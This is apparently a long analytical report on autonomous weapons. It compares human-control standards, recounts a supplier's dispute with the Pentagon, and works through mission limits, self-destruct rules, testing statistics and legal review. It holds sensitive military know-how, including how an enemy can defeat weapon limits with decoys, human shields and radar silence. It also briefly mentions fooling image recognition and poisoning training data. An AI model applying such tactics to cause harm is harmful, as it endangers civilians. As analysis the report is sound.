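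Türkiye and the ICRC are closer on constant control than they may sound. The ICRC had told the group earlier that week that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. People can control those effects beforehand by choosing the place, time and targets. Bangladesh was stricter in the same debate, saying that human involvement must not become merely remote or procedural.

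"Self-protection" in Türkiye's statement is more worrying than navigation, which rarely kills anyone. A drone allowed to protect itself could attack a radar, a gun crew or a man pointing something at it, and its operator may not have considered any of these when approving the mission. Prior authorisation is a reasonable answer only if the person who gave it could foresee what the drone would attack.

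Singapore objected on operational grounds to a proposed phrase that would have required people to keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the system's operation. Its delegate cited air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and no operator has time to intervene meaningfully. The delegation also argued that imposing constant control would contradict the idea of autonomy.

This is a convincing objection to requiring a person to approve every shot. It is weaker for attacks, because a drone searching a town for lorries has minutes to act and can go wrong in many more ways than a ship's gun in open sea. Jamming is a better reason than speed for autonomy in attacks. But a person can select a lorry before the link drops and let the drone finish the attack, as Ukrainian operators could in Operation Spiderweb. None of the four standards forbids that as such, because a person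 has selected the target.

Some scholars deny that a weapon itself must be able to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that distinction is a duty of the people who choose how to use a weapon. On this view, an officer who knows that only enemy tanks are in a valley may lawfully use a crude autonomous weapon there. The ICRC accepts that the duty falls on people but replies, in effect, that the officer's knowledge goes out of date. A commander can establish before an attack that everyone in a trench is an enemy soldier, but not that none of them will have surrendered by the time the drone arrives. The article seems right about tanks in a valley with no one else in it, but the ICRC has the better argument about attacks on people. A commander who relied on the article for such an attack would need to keep the time between the last human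 check and the strike very short.

Russia goes further than any of these. It sees no convincing case for additional restrictions and believes autonomous weapons can reduce harm. It accepts that human control matters but wants each state to decide on its forms and methods, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Austria warned at the meeting that many different national approaches and interpretations could undermine the law. If each government defines control for itself, other states can't easily show that a government has failed to exercise it.

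Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher, suggests replacing "control" with "command". In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), she compares military orders with directives in which patients specify the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Her "advance control directive" would let commanders deliberate at length before a mission, authorise actions for situations that may unfold too fast to supervise, and accept responsibility for those actions.

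The idea describes what many officers already do, and a written directive would give investigators something to examine afterwards. However, a patient's directive may not anticipate the course of an illness, and combat routinely develops in ways a commander did not foresee. A commander who carefully prepares a directive from an outdated target record will still authorise the wrong attack. "Command" therefore works best as a description of who is responsible, and it still needs limits on how much circumstances may change before someone has to reassess them.

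### Britain and its NATO allies

British policy since 2022 has opposed weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life cycle. "Involvement" is weaker than the "control" campaigners want, though the two standards sound similar, because a person can be involved by setting requirements years before a weapon is used. A House of Lords committee asked the government in 2023 to adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined.

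In September 2026, Britain explained its position in more detail than before. Its delegate argued that the law requires judgements about an attack's expected effects and military advantage, and that forces put those judgements into practice through measures of control. These measures can apply to people, to the weapon, or to where and how forces use it. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate warned that focusing too narrowly on responsibility "at a single point in the lifecycle" would neglect the governance that surrounds a weapon.

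On the British view, a machine may choose the target if a person has judged the attack lawful and the surrounding controls are good enough. The strength of this position is that it counts testing, training and narrow orders as control, and these do prevent bad strikes. Its weakness is that responsibility can become so spread out that nobody judges the particular attack, even though each person has done something that counts as control. For example, designers may rely on the commander to choose a safe area, while the commander relies on the designers to have made a safe weapon.

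NATO allies differ on how much human control to require. Portugal wanted control to be inherently human, and Greece placed judgement and control within a human chain of command. Canada accepted direct or indirect control, before or during an attack, provided that a person determines how much is necessary. Türkiye opposes using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty. An allied force could therefore include units whose governments interpret the same UN paragraph differently.

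The allies had agreed on more when they discussed AI in general. The principles of responsible use in NATO's 2021 AI strategy include reliability, explainability and traceability, qualities that the UN group removed from its text. NATO's principles are voluntary, and some governments seem more willing to make such commitments to allies than to put them in a document that might become a treaty.

### Whether a supplier may refuse

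Governments write all of these rules for armed forces, but in early 2026 a supplier tried to set one. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept any lawful use.

No American law prohibits autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" would include them as long as an attack complied with the law of war and the Pentagon followed its own directive. Officials said they had no plans for the uses that worried Anthropic, and argued that a private company should not decide how the military operates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on 26 February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He did not object to such weapons in principle,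 and accepted that they might one day prove critical to national defence.

The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a category usually associated with foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. Under its published terms, OpenAI's systems may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That condition is weaker than it seems, because the Pentagon's main policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the Pentagon can change that policy.

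Anthropic sued. In late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under a different statute while it considered the case. Both rulings were preliminary and concerned the government's treatment of a supplier, not how much human control the law requires.

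Both sides had a reasonable point. An elected government should decide how its forces fight, and commanders can't plan around a supplier who might object in the middle of a war. But a manufacturer often knows best how its product fails, and engineers routinely tell buyers not to use equipment beyond its tested limits. A supplier can defend a refusal more easily on grounds of reliability than policy, because new evidence could settle a dispute about reliability. Such a refusal is still a poor substitute for a public rule, since it covers only one company's product and the military can turn to another supplier, as it did within a day.

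### What each standard would forbid

The standards are easiest to compare when applied to the same weapons, as in the table. Each attack is assumed to meet the ordinary rules of war as well. The last column uses "meaningful" control as Article 36 spelled it out.

| Use | US directive | UN group | ICRC | Stop Killer Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires at incoming missiles while the crew watches | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, with restrictions |
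| A drone hunts one type of tank in a small area without civilians | Allowed after senior review | Allowed, with control measures | Allowed, with control measures | Allowed if users understand and limit it |
| A drone attacks any lorry on a road that the enemy uses for supplies | Allowed after senior review | Allowed if users can limit the effects | Forbidden | Depends on how the treaty defines control |
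| A drone attacks anyone carrying a rifle | Allowed after senior review | Allowed if users can limit the effects | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A weapon adds new kinds of target to its list in flight | No specific ban | Not without human intervention | Not without human intervention | Forbidden |

The ICRC differs from everyone else on the lorry. It would restrict targets to military objectives by nature, which would rule out the attack even on a road that seems to carry only military traffic, because an ordinary lorry becomes a target through its use. This would be a real loss for commanders, since supply lorries are valuable targets and a force under heavy jamming may not have enough operators to select each one. But the rule is easy to teach and fairly easy to apply, which is hard to claim for the terms "meaningful", "appropriate" or "context-appropriate".

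The positions differ most over the armed man on foot. The Pentagon and the UN group would let a machine select him under some conditions, while the ICRC and the campaigners would not allow it under any. The case for a ban is stronger here than for anything else in the table, because a soldier can surrender in a second and there is no publicly known way for a drone to recognise this reliably in combat. A ban here would also sacrifice the most military capability, because much of the drone war in Ukraine is against infantry. It would still let a person select each soldier.

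As written, the American directive forbids the least of the four, but it is the only one already in force. Officials can use it to stop a weapon that the UN group's elements would only discourage. A government could adopt the ICRC's two rules as national policy without waiting for a treaty, but its forces would then accept limits that their enemies might not.

The standards of the UN group, the ICRC and the campaigners cover only weapons that can select their own targets. The American directive also requires appropriate human judgment over semi-autonomous weapons, but a person can exercise that judgment from an outdated record. None of the four standards would therefore have done much to prevent the strike in Minab, where planners almost certainly chose the building themselves. The House committee's proposal to extend the American directive to mission planning would come closer to addressing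 that failure than any of them.

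## Setting limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks

None of the main standards for human control sets a maximum size for the search area or a maximum duration for the search. Someone has to choose those figures before each mission, and can also limit the types of target and the number of attacks.

American designers have used such limits for decades. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work, describes several older weapons that searched for their own targets. The CAPTOR mine, which entered service in 1979, was a torpedo in a capsule anchored to the deep sea floor. Its sonar listened only for submarines. LOCAAS, a small flying munition developed after the 1991 Gulf War to find missile launchers, could fly up to 70 miles and then search about 62 square miles for anything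 that matched its library of approved targets.

LOCAAS did well in tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong object was too high, especially over a larger area or a longer mission. CAPTOR could wait much longer because it stayed in one place and few other things in deep water sound like a submarine. A strict limit of one kind can partly make up for a loose limit of another. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Swedish research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, similarly calls for weapons that operate for long periods to have narrower target profiles and tighter boundaries.

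### Who sets them

The designer sets the outer limits on use by deciding which target profiles the weapon stores, how far it can search, how long it can stay in the air and how many warheads it carries. Legal reviewers and senior officials might approve only part of what the design allows. The commander then narrows the limits for each mission, and an operator enters the settings. People at each stage should be able to tighten the limits they receive but not loosen them, so the software should reject a search area larger than the approved maximum.

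Even when a weapon is carefully designed, the commander still has to set limits on its use. Boulanin and colleagues argue that decisions made early in a weapon's life can't replace controls at the point of use, because only the people planning a particular attack can judge its circumstances. But the designer has to give them settings to adjust, such as a timer that lets a commander set a half-hour limit.

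In *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (UN Institute for Disarmament Research, 2026), Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina suggest that planners first describe the weapon's intended use and what the law requires in that setting. Planners would then derive the technical requirements, such as how precisely the weapon must keep to a boundary or whether a person must be able to override it.

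An invented mission shows how the limits work. Ten mobile air-defence radars protect a valley of 80 square kilometres, which transport aircraft have to cross that night. The valley holds about 1,000 objects large enough for a weapon's sensors to examine, including the radars, lorries, farm machines, sheds and masts. Eight of the radars stand around a ridge in the north, and two are at the edge of a village in the south. Civilians still use a minor road along the foot of the ridge.

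The commander has twelve loitering weapons. Each carries one warhead and is destroyed when it attacks. They need 20 minutes to reach the valley. The enemy is jamming radio links, so nobody can approve each attack, and the weapons will select their own targets.

| Limit | Designer's maximum | Commander's setting |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Five models of military radar | The two models known to be in the valley |
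| Area | 200 square kilometres | 10 square kilometres around the ridge |
| Time spent searching | Four hours | Half an hour |
| Number of attacks | Twelve | Eight |

### Target types and area

In tests, the weapons' software recognised 95 percent of real radars and mistook 1 percent of other objects for radars. That sounds like a reliable system, but its results depend on how many other objects it examines:

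share of identifications that are correct = radars recognised ÷ (radars recognised + other objects mistaken for radars)

Across the whole valley, the software would recognise 9.5 of the 10 radars on average. It would also mistake 1 percent of the other 990 objects, or 9.9 of them, for radars. Only 9.5 of its 19.4 identifications, about 49 percent, would be correct. A commander who had read "95 percent" in the test report might be surprised that about half of the strikes would hit something else.

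The area around the ridge has 100 objects, eight of which are radars. On average, the software would recognise 7.6 of the radars and mistake 0.92 of the other 92 objects for radars, so about 89 percent of its identifications would be correct. The commander has given up attacking two radars, which can still guide missiles at aircraft in the south of the valley. In return, the expected number of mistaken identifications has fallen by more than 90 percent.

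A narrower target profile could achieve a similar result. If it matched only 80 percent of radars and 0.1 percent of other objects, it would find eight radars and about one other object across the whole valley, so 89 percent of its matches would again be correct. But engineers would have to develop and test that profile, whereas a commander can quickly draw a smaller box on a map.

Even about one wrong identification per mission may be too many. The ICRC would consider an attack indiscriminate if the user activated such a weapon where they could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to set it off. The commander's staff therefore need to know what the other 92 objects are. If 62 of them are in farmyards or beside the road, and no radar is in those places, the commander can exclude those places from the search. The weapons then examine only the eight radars and 30 other objects.

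| | Whole valley | Ridge | Ridge with excluded areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radars | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Other objects | 990 | 92 | 30 |
| Radars recognised, on average | 9.5 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Other objects mistaken, on average | 9.9 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Share of identifications correct | 49% | 89% | 96% |
| Chance of at least one mistake | Nearly 100% | 60% | 26% |

These calculations assume that the weapons examine each object once, that all objects of the same kind are equally likely to confuse the software, and that the error rates from testing hold in the valley that night. The last row also assumes that one mistake doesn't make another more likely.

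Each assumption could fail. Weapons that circle for hours pass over the same objects many times. If every pass carried an independent 1 percent chance of a mistake, the software would misidentify almost 10 percent of the other objects at least once in ten passes. In practice, it would probably misidentify the same objects repeatedly. A type of harvester that looks like a radar from above might account for most of the 1 percent, and a farming valley in August could contain forty of them.

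Limiting the types of target also makes the weapons less useful militarily. If the enemy has brought in a third model of radar, the weapons will not attack it, nor will they attack missile launchers and command vehicles, even those in plain view. A commander could add these to the list, but each new target profile adds ways for the weapons to misidentify objects.

### Time

The staff may have checked that the road was empty, but that knowledge goes out of date. Suppose that, from watching the road, they estimate that civilians arrive on average 0.2 times an hour, or once every five hours. The chance that none has arrived after t hours is:

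e^(−0.2t)

Here e is about 2.718. The chance that the area stays free of civilians is 90 percent after half an hour, 67 percent after two hours and 37 percent after five, so a weapon left to search for five hours will more likely than not share the area with civilians for part of that time.

The formula assumes that the area was empty at the start and that people arrive independently at a steady rate. Real traffic is seldom so regular. Farmers go out in the morning, and a family fleeing a bombardment may have twenty others behind it. The attack itself may send people onto the road. The staff have also estimated the rate from perhaps a day or two of watching, when they might have seen five groups or ten. A sensible commander would check whether the plan still looks acceptable at a higher rate than the average.

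The relevant time runs from when somebody last checked the road. If that was just before launch, 20 minutes pass before the weapons begin to search. By the end of a half-hour search, 50 minutes have passed, and the chance that nobody has come is 85 percent rather than 90. A second check while the weapons are in flight would bring the chance back to 90 percent, provided that the staff could still cancel the search.

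A commander can also choose an acceptable risk first and calculate the time limit from it. For a 95 percent chance that nobody has arrived, the limit is about 15 minutes after the last check. The weapons may not be able to reach the ridge in that time, in which case the commander needs a closer launch site, a later check, another weapon or a closed road. Boulanin and colleagues treat barriers, warnings and exclusion zones as controls on the surroundings, separate from controls on the weapon. At the ridge, a checkpoint at each end of the road might protect civilians better than a shorter search.

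Crews often switch radars on only when they need them, so a radar that stays silent throughout a half-hour search may survive. If two hours of searching are necessary, the commander could send the weapons in four half-hour waves and have someone confirm before each wave that the road is clear.

The waves shorten the time the weapons go on searching after someone arrives. If people stay once they have arrived, the weapons would search with civilians present for an average of about 21 minutes during a continuous two-hour mission, but for only about six minutes in total over the four waves. The chance that someone arrives during a search is about 33 percent either way. The waves require more weapons and more flights, and give the enemy more warning.

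The area a weapon has to search also depends on how long ago its target was located. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile, another weapon that CNAS describes, flew towards a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing there, searched the area that the ship could have reached since launch. That area grows with the square of the delay. A lorry-mounted radar that drives at 30 kilometres an hour could, if the ground allows, be anywhere within 10 kilometres after 20 minutes and within 20 kilometres after 40 minutes, which is a circle four times as large. Late information about a target therefore pushes a commander to set a larger search area, which contains more objects that are not targets.

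### The number of attacks

Capping the number of attacks reduces the total number of mistakes but not the share of attacks that are mistakes. If all twelve weapons searched the whole valley, about six would hit something other than a radar. If only eight searched it, about four would. If those eight searched only around the ridge, with no areas excluded, about seven would hit radars and about one would hit something else.

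The limits on targets, area and time depend on estimates of how many objects are in the area, how often the software errs and how often civilians use the road. A cap on the number of attacks still holds if all of these estimates are wrong. If the valley turns out to be full of harvesters that look like radars, a group limited to eight attacks can destroy at most eight of them. It is therefore odd that the UN group's wording omitted this limit in the final week of its talks.

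A cap on the number of attacks is also the easiest limit to enforce, because the commander can launch only as many single-warhead weapons as the cap allows. Eight such weapons can't make more than eight attacks, whereas twelve sharing a quota of eight would have to signal one another when they attack, which jamming could prevent. But launching only eight leaves no spares in the air if the enemy shoots some down, and the commander may need a second mission to attack the remaining targets.

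The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions provides a precedent. It allows some weapons that release smaller munitions over an area, but only if each weapon releases fewer than ten and each small munition can detect and engage a single target object. The small munitions must also have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 small munitions, called skeets, each of which can select an armoured vehicle by itself. It would fail the convention's test, but the United States hasn't joined. CNAS notes that the skeets attack within seconds, so supervising each one would take 40 operators. Because such supervision is impractical, the number of skeets that one decision releases matters.

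The number of attacks also affects proportionality. In the ICRC's view, an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, so that is when the user must weigh every strike it might make. When loitering weapons attack radars as part of a larger operation against an air-defence system, the user may judge the advantage of each strike in light of the whole operation. Destroying the fifth radar is worth more if it opens the valley to aircraft, but much less if two radars in the south will keep it closed anyway. A commander who has left those two out should account for that.

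### Restraint built into the weapon

Some limits have to work after people have lost contact with the weapon or forgotten about it. States first agreed on such requirements for mines. A 1907 Hague convention banned unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the person who laid them, and it required anchored ones to become harmless as soon as they broke loose.

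The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has more detailed rules for mines on land, in its Amended Protocol II of 1996. The protocol distinguishes self-destruction, in which a mechanism destroys the munition; self-neutralisation, in which a mechanism makes it inoperable; and self-deactivation, in which a part it needs, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted. When aircraft or artillery scatter anti-personnel mines, no more than 10 percent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. A back-up self-deactivation feature must ensure that no more than one mine in a thousand still works after 120 days. If the two features fail independently, the back-up can fail in about one in a hundred of the mines that did not self-destruct. Most states have since banned anti-personnel mines because they thought such precautions inadequate for weapons that are set off by their victims.

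For autonomous weapons that users can't switch off, the ICRC proposes an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism with a back-up self-deactivation feature. The back-up would disable the weapon once it "no longer serves the military purpose for which it was launched". The wording closely follows the protocol's rule for scattered anti-vehicle mines and gives no failure rate or deadline. The stricter rule for anti-personnel mines is a better model for a technical requirement, with time limits in hours instead of days. A buyer might require that no more than one weapon in a thousand can still attack ten minutes after its search time ends.

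Running out of fuel isn't enough to end a loitering weapon's flight safely, because a weapon that glides into a field with a live warhead becomes something like a mine. If it explodes in the air instead, it may injure people below, and if it lands harmless but intact, the enemy can take it apart. A weapon that flies back to base can reveal the base's location to the enemy. For the ridge, the commander might choose a piece of empty ground where the weapons go to destroy themselves, though flying there would use some of the fuel they could have used for searching.

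If a weapon may misjudge its position by 100 metres, the boundary of an excluded area has to lie at least that far from whatever it protects, plus the distance at which the blast is dangerous. Jamming or false satellite signals can make the error far larger. A list of excluded places also depends on accurate records. One based on the outdated record in Minab would have omitted the school.

A weapon that is safe by default does not attack when an input is missing or doubtful. If the operator leaves the search area blank, the weapon should treat it as zero rather than unlimited. A weapon that can't establish its position should assume it is outside the permitted area. The 2012 version of the American directive, which CNAS quotes, required weapons to complete engagements in a time frame consistent with commanders' and operators' intentions, or else to stop or seek further instructions from an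 operator. The 2023 version extends this rule to the geographic area. The same problem is harder when a weapon loses its communications link.

Built-in limits such as self-deactivation timers help commanders obey the law but don't ensure that they do. The ICRC argues that a self-deactivation mechanism does not in itself satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. A commander who sends weapons over a busy road, for example, can't use the timer as an excuse.

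### The always/never dilemma

Holding fire isn't always safe. If a ship's automatic gun doesn't shoot because of a doubtful reading, an incoming missile may kill the crew. Designers of nuclear weapons have already faced this problem. In testimony to the US Senate, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) described what he calls the "always/never dilemma" as central to nuclear command and control. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes its two requirements: the weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it, and never without a lawful order. Measures that help meet one requirement tend to make the other harder to meet.

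Coded locks are the best-known measure for ensuring that nuclear weapons are never used without authorisation. In 1962 the United States began fitting them to its nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were on allied bases or aircraft. Anyone who seized a bomb without the code would have great difficulty setting it off. But a crew with a genuine order and no code can't use the weapon either. The US Navy long resisted putting the locks on its submarines' missiles because a submarine might be out of contact when its missiles were needed. President Eisenhower had already tried to ensure that nuclear weapons could always be used when needed, by authorising some commanders in advance to use them if they couldn't reach him.

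People can also defeat a lock they find inconvenient. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that for years the Air Force had set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the lock offered no real protection because the people in charge of it had put being able to launch ahead of preventing an unauthorized launch.

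In tests, the software used in the valley fails to recognise 5 percent of real radars, which is a failure of "always", and mistakes 1 percent of other objects for radars, which is a failure of "never". Tightening the profile usually raises the first figure and lowers the second. Governments strongly favour "never" for nuclear weapons, because a single mistake could be catastrophic and they hardly ever expect to use one. An army that launches hundreds of drones a day will be under more pressure to favour "always". If a safeguard makes one in ten good attacks fail, crews will probably ask for a way to turn it off, and some will find one.

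The comparison with nuclear locks is limited because a lock checks only that the right person gave the order, not that the order was a good one. An autonomous weapon can stay within its permitted area even if that area contains a school.

### How an enemy may respond

An enemy who knows the limits can plan around them. In the fictional war that Persi Paoli and colleagues use for their air scenarios, the weaker state relies on dispersion, mobility and deception, and accepts local losses to keep fighting. In their scenario for a strike on air-defence radars, the attackers may not have mapped the whole network, and some defences may survive the first strike. The defenders of the valley could respond to each limit.

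Radar crews can wait out the time limit by switching their radars off. In 1999 NATO aircraft fired more than 700 anti-radar missiles over Yugoslavia, but Serbian crews kept their radars off much of the time, and most of their mobile missile batteries survived. The silence still helped NATO, because a crew with its radar off has trouble aiming at aircraft. If the transport aircraft need only half an hour to cross the valley, having the radars off for that long protects them nearly as well as destroying eight radars would, but not if they will be crossing all week.

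The enemy may notice that no attacks ever happen within 300 metres of the village and get around the area limit by driving the other eight radars there. The law forbids using civilians to shield military objectives, but it also obliges the attacker to go on protecting those civilians, so the enemy's violation may well work. The commander can then use a weapon that a person aims, wait for the radars to leave, or route the aircraft around the valley.

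An enemy can use decoys to exploit the limits on target types and on the number of attacks. If it placed eight imitation radars around the ridge, and the software was as likely to attack each of them as a real one, about half of the eight attacks would hit imitations. This would waste weapons without necessarily harming anyone. But a decoy beside the road would bring an explosion closer to civilians, so the commander has to consider what the enemy could place near them as well as what is already there.

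Secrecy can make some of these limits harder for an enemy to exploit. A commander can vary the search time between missions and keep the boundaries of any area secret, though the enemy will still learn from captured weapons and from watching where strikes fall. A rule that confines autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature has to be public for other states to hold a government to it, but it reveals only that radars are possible targets, which their crews already know. Knowing the half-hour limit would help those crews much more, and the proposed standards wouldn't require a commander to publish it.

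## Testing and legal review before use

The commander in the valley relied on a test report for the error rates of the weapons' software. Before anyone could use those weapons, testers had to measure the rates, officials had to decide whether they were low enough, and lawyers had to judge whether the weapons were lawful. The United States has published its procedure for this in Directive 3000.09.

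### The American procedure

The directive's reviews don't cover early research, including laboratory work and field experiments, a Pentagon official told reporters in 2023, according to the defence news site Breaking Defense. The first review comes before formal development, when the Pentagon commits to engineering a particular weapon.

By then the programme needs test plans and a preliminary legal review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine both. Under the Department of Defense directive, they must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment and keeps attacks within the intended time and area. They also check that the design and planned tactics account for the risk to people and objects that aren't targets.

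Testers then verify that engineers built the system to its specification and validate that the specification suits the task. Software that correctly flags every rotating antenna could pass verification and fail validation, because civilian airports have rotating antennas too. In developmental testing, engineers try the weapon under controlled conditions, while in operational testing, ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions against people playing an enemy who changes tactics. The directive requires all of this for semi-autonomous weapons as well, and testers must look for behaviour that the designers didn't anticipate.

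The second senior review comes before fielding. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering in this review. The three officials check the test results, the operators' training, the controls for switching functions off and the completed legal review. They also need evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it later behaves in unintended ways. "Fielding" covers any operational use, even of a prototype, so sending a few experimental drones to a war would count.

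The directive requires "sufficient confidence" and defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but it doesn't state how often a weapon may attack the wrong target. No maximum rate for any weapon appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether a weapon passed because it was reliable or because the reviewers accepted a high rate of unintended attacks. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the update of the directive, also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, to be published only "where appropriate".

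### Exemptions and waivers

Semi-autonomous weapons and most supervised defences are exempt from the senior reviews. So are autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers.

Whether a weapon is exempt from senior review depends on how the Pentagon intends to use it. Just Security points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously, but militaries field them as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone. A weapon with both modes needs senior review if the Pentagon intends to use the autonomous one. Otherwise the capability can stay in the software until a commander wants to use it. The commander would need approval first, but the request would come during a war, from people who already had the weapon.

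Another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against enemy equipment. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that much depends on the word "defending". In his example, a supply robot with an automatic cannon strays near a tank formation and fights it, though no senior official has reviewed the weapon. The exemption applies because tanks count as equipment, even with people inside.

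If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews, and the directive sets no expiry date for a waiver. The directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply.

It is hard to tell how often these reviews and waivers have happened. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed a senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon would no longer answer the question. A law passed in December 2024 requires annual reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but there seems to be no public list of the weapons that have passed a review or received a waiver.

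### Legal review under Article 36

Most countries' duty to review weapons comes from a treaty. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". (The British campaign group Article 36 took its name from this provision.)

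About 175 states have joined the protocol, including Russia, Ukraine, China and Britain. The United States, Israel, Iran, India and Türkiye have not. The United States has nevertheless reviewed its weapons since 1974 under its own policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when a military service buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The ICRC argues that every state has to review its weapons, because without a review it can't be sure of using them lawfully, but not all states outside the protocol accept this duty.

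A reviewer first checks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, then considers whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether users can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects. For an autonomous weapon, the answer to that last question depends heavily on test results. A lawyer reviewing the radar-hunting weapon would need to know how often it mistakes other objects for radars, and in what surroundings.

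The reviewer judges the weapon in its normal or expected use, so few weapons fail completely. The radar weapon would probably pass for use over empty hills, and a careful reviewer would attach conditions, such as a ban on searching towns. Approval doesn't replace the commander's judgement of each attack.

The weakness of Article 36 is that each state reviews its own weapons, generally in secret. The protocol creates no body to check the results and doesn't require states to publish them. Only a minority of members are known to have a regular review procedure. A state that buys a foreign drone must review it too, but the manufacturer may refuse to share the training data or test results.

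Reviewers can also run short of time. A Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons calls for legal reviews generally within 10 days after reviewers receive the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Officials who refuse a request must record their reasons and send them to a joint task force. Ten days may be plenty for a jammer much like one that lawyers have already approved, but it is very little for an interceptor that chooses its own targets above a city.

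### What a clean test record shows

Suppose testers run n trials and the weapon never attacks the wrong object. If its true rate of wrong attacks is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Testers can look for the rate at which a clean record would be only 5 percent likely, and treat any higher rate as implausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a weapon completes n trials without an error, the 95 percent upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 such trials the bound is about 1 percent, so a weapon that attacked the wrong object once in every hundred trials would still have roughly a 5 percent chance of passing all 300.

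The table applies the bound to 2,000 attacks, the number of targets US forces reportedly struck in the first 96 hours of the war with Iran.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the rate of wrong attacks | Wrong attacks in 2,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 190 |
| 300 | About 1% | About 20 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 2 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | About 0.2 |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but the trials alone can't show that. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a wrong attack, or more than four years of testing at 20 trials a day. A single wrong attack raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so testers who see one need about 470 trials in total, with no other wrong attacks, to claim a rate below 1 percent.

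They also have to decide what counts as a trial. The valley software's 1 percent error rate was per object, so it had a 60 percent chance of making at least one mistake around the ridge. A bound of 1 percent per attack would be much more reassuring, so a report that gives a percentage without the unit is close to useless.

Repeating a trial doesn't always add much evidence. If the software's mistakes depend mainly on the type of vehicle, thirty flights past the same ten vehicles provide little more evidence than ten trials. With no errors in ten trials, the exact 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is about 26 percent.

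Loitering weapons destroy themselves when they attack, which makes live trials expensive. Testers can fly them without warheads, replay recorded scenes through the software, or run millions of trials in a simulator. A million simulated trials without a failure would put the failure rate below about 3 in a million, but only in the simulator. If the simulator's designers left out harvesters, more runs won't reveal whether the software mistakes them for radars.

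### Why combat breaks the assumption

The 3/n formula works only if the trials resemble the weapon's later use. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong object in 0.1 percent of attacks in clear air and 10 percent in smoke. If testers run 285 of their 300 trials in clear air and 15 in smoke, it will fail in about 0.6 percent of trials on average. In a battle where half the attacks take place in smoke, it will fail in about 5 percent of attacks.

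Testers could easily miss a weapon's failures in smoke. A weapon with a 10 percent failure rate in smoke has about a one in five chance of getting through 15 trials in those conditions without a mistake. Even if it does, those trials show only that its failure rate in smoke is below about 18 percent. A commander who sees only the combined failure rate for all test conditions would be wrong to rely on it in a burning town.

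Using a system in a new place can cause similar problems. ARI reports that Project Maven's image software had been trained mainly on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When the US military used it to follow refugee movements in Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion, it was of little use until its training data included satellite images of Ukraine. Its earlier results came from other landscapes, so they didn't show how well it would work there.

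An enemy will also look for conditions in which the weapon fails. ARI cites a demonstration in which pieces of tape on a stop sign caused an image-recognition system to read it as a speed limit sign. An enemy might also corrupt the training data so that the software misreads certain vehicles, and testers who draw their test images from the same data may never notice. Gallego raised the possibility that an adversary could provoke an incident involving a hastily fielded American weapon so that allies would restrict US access to their bases.

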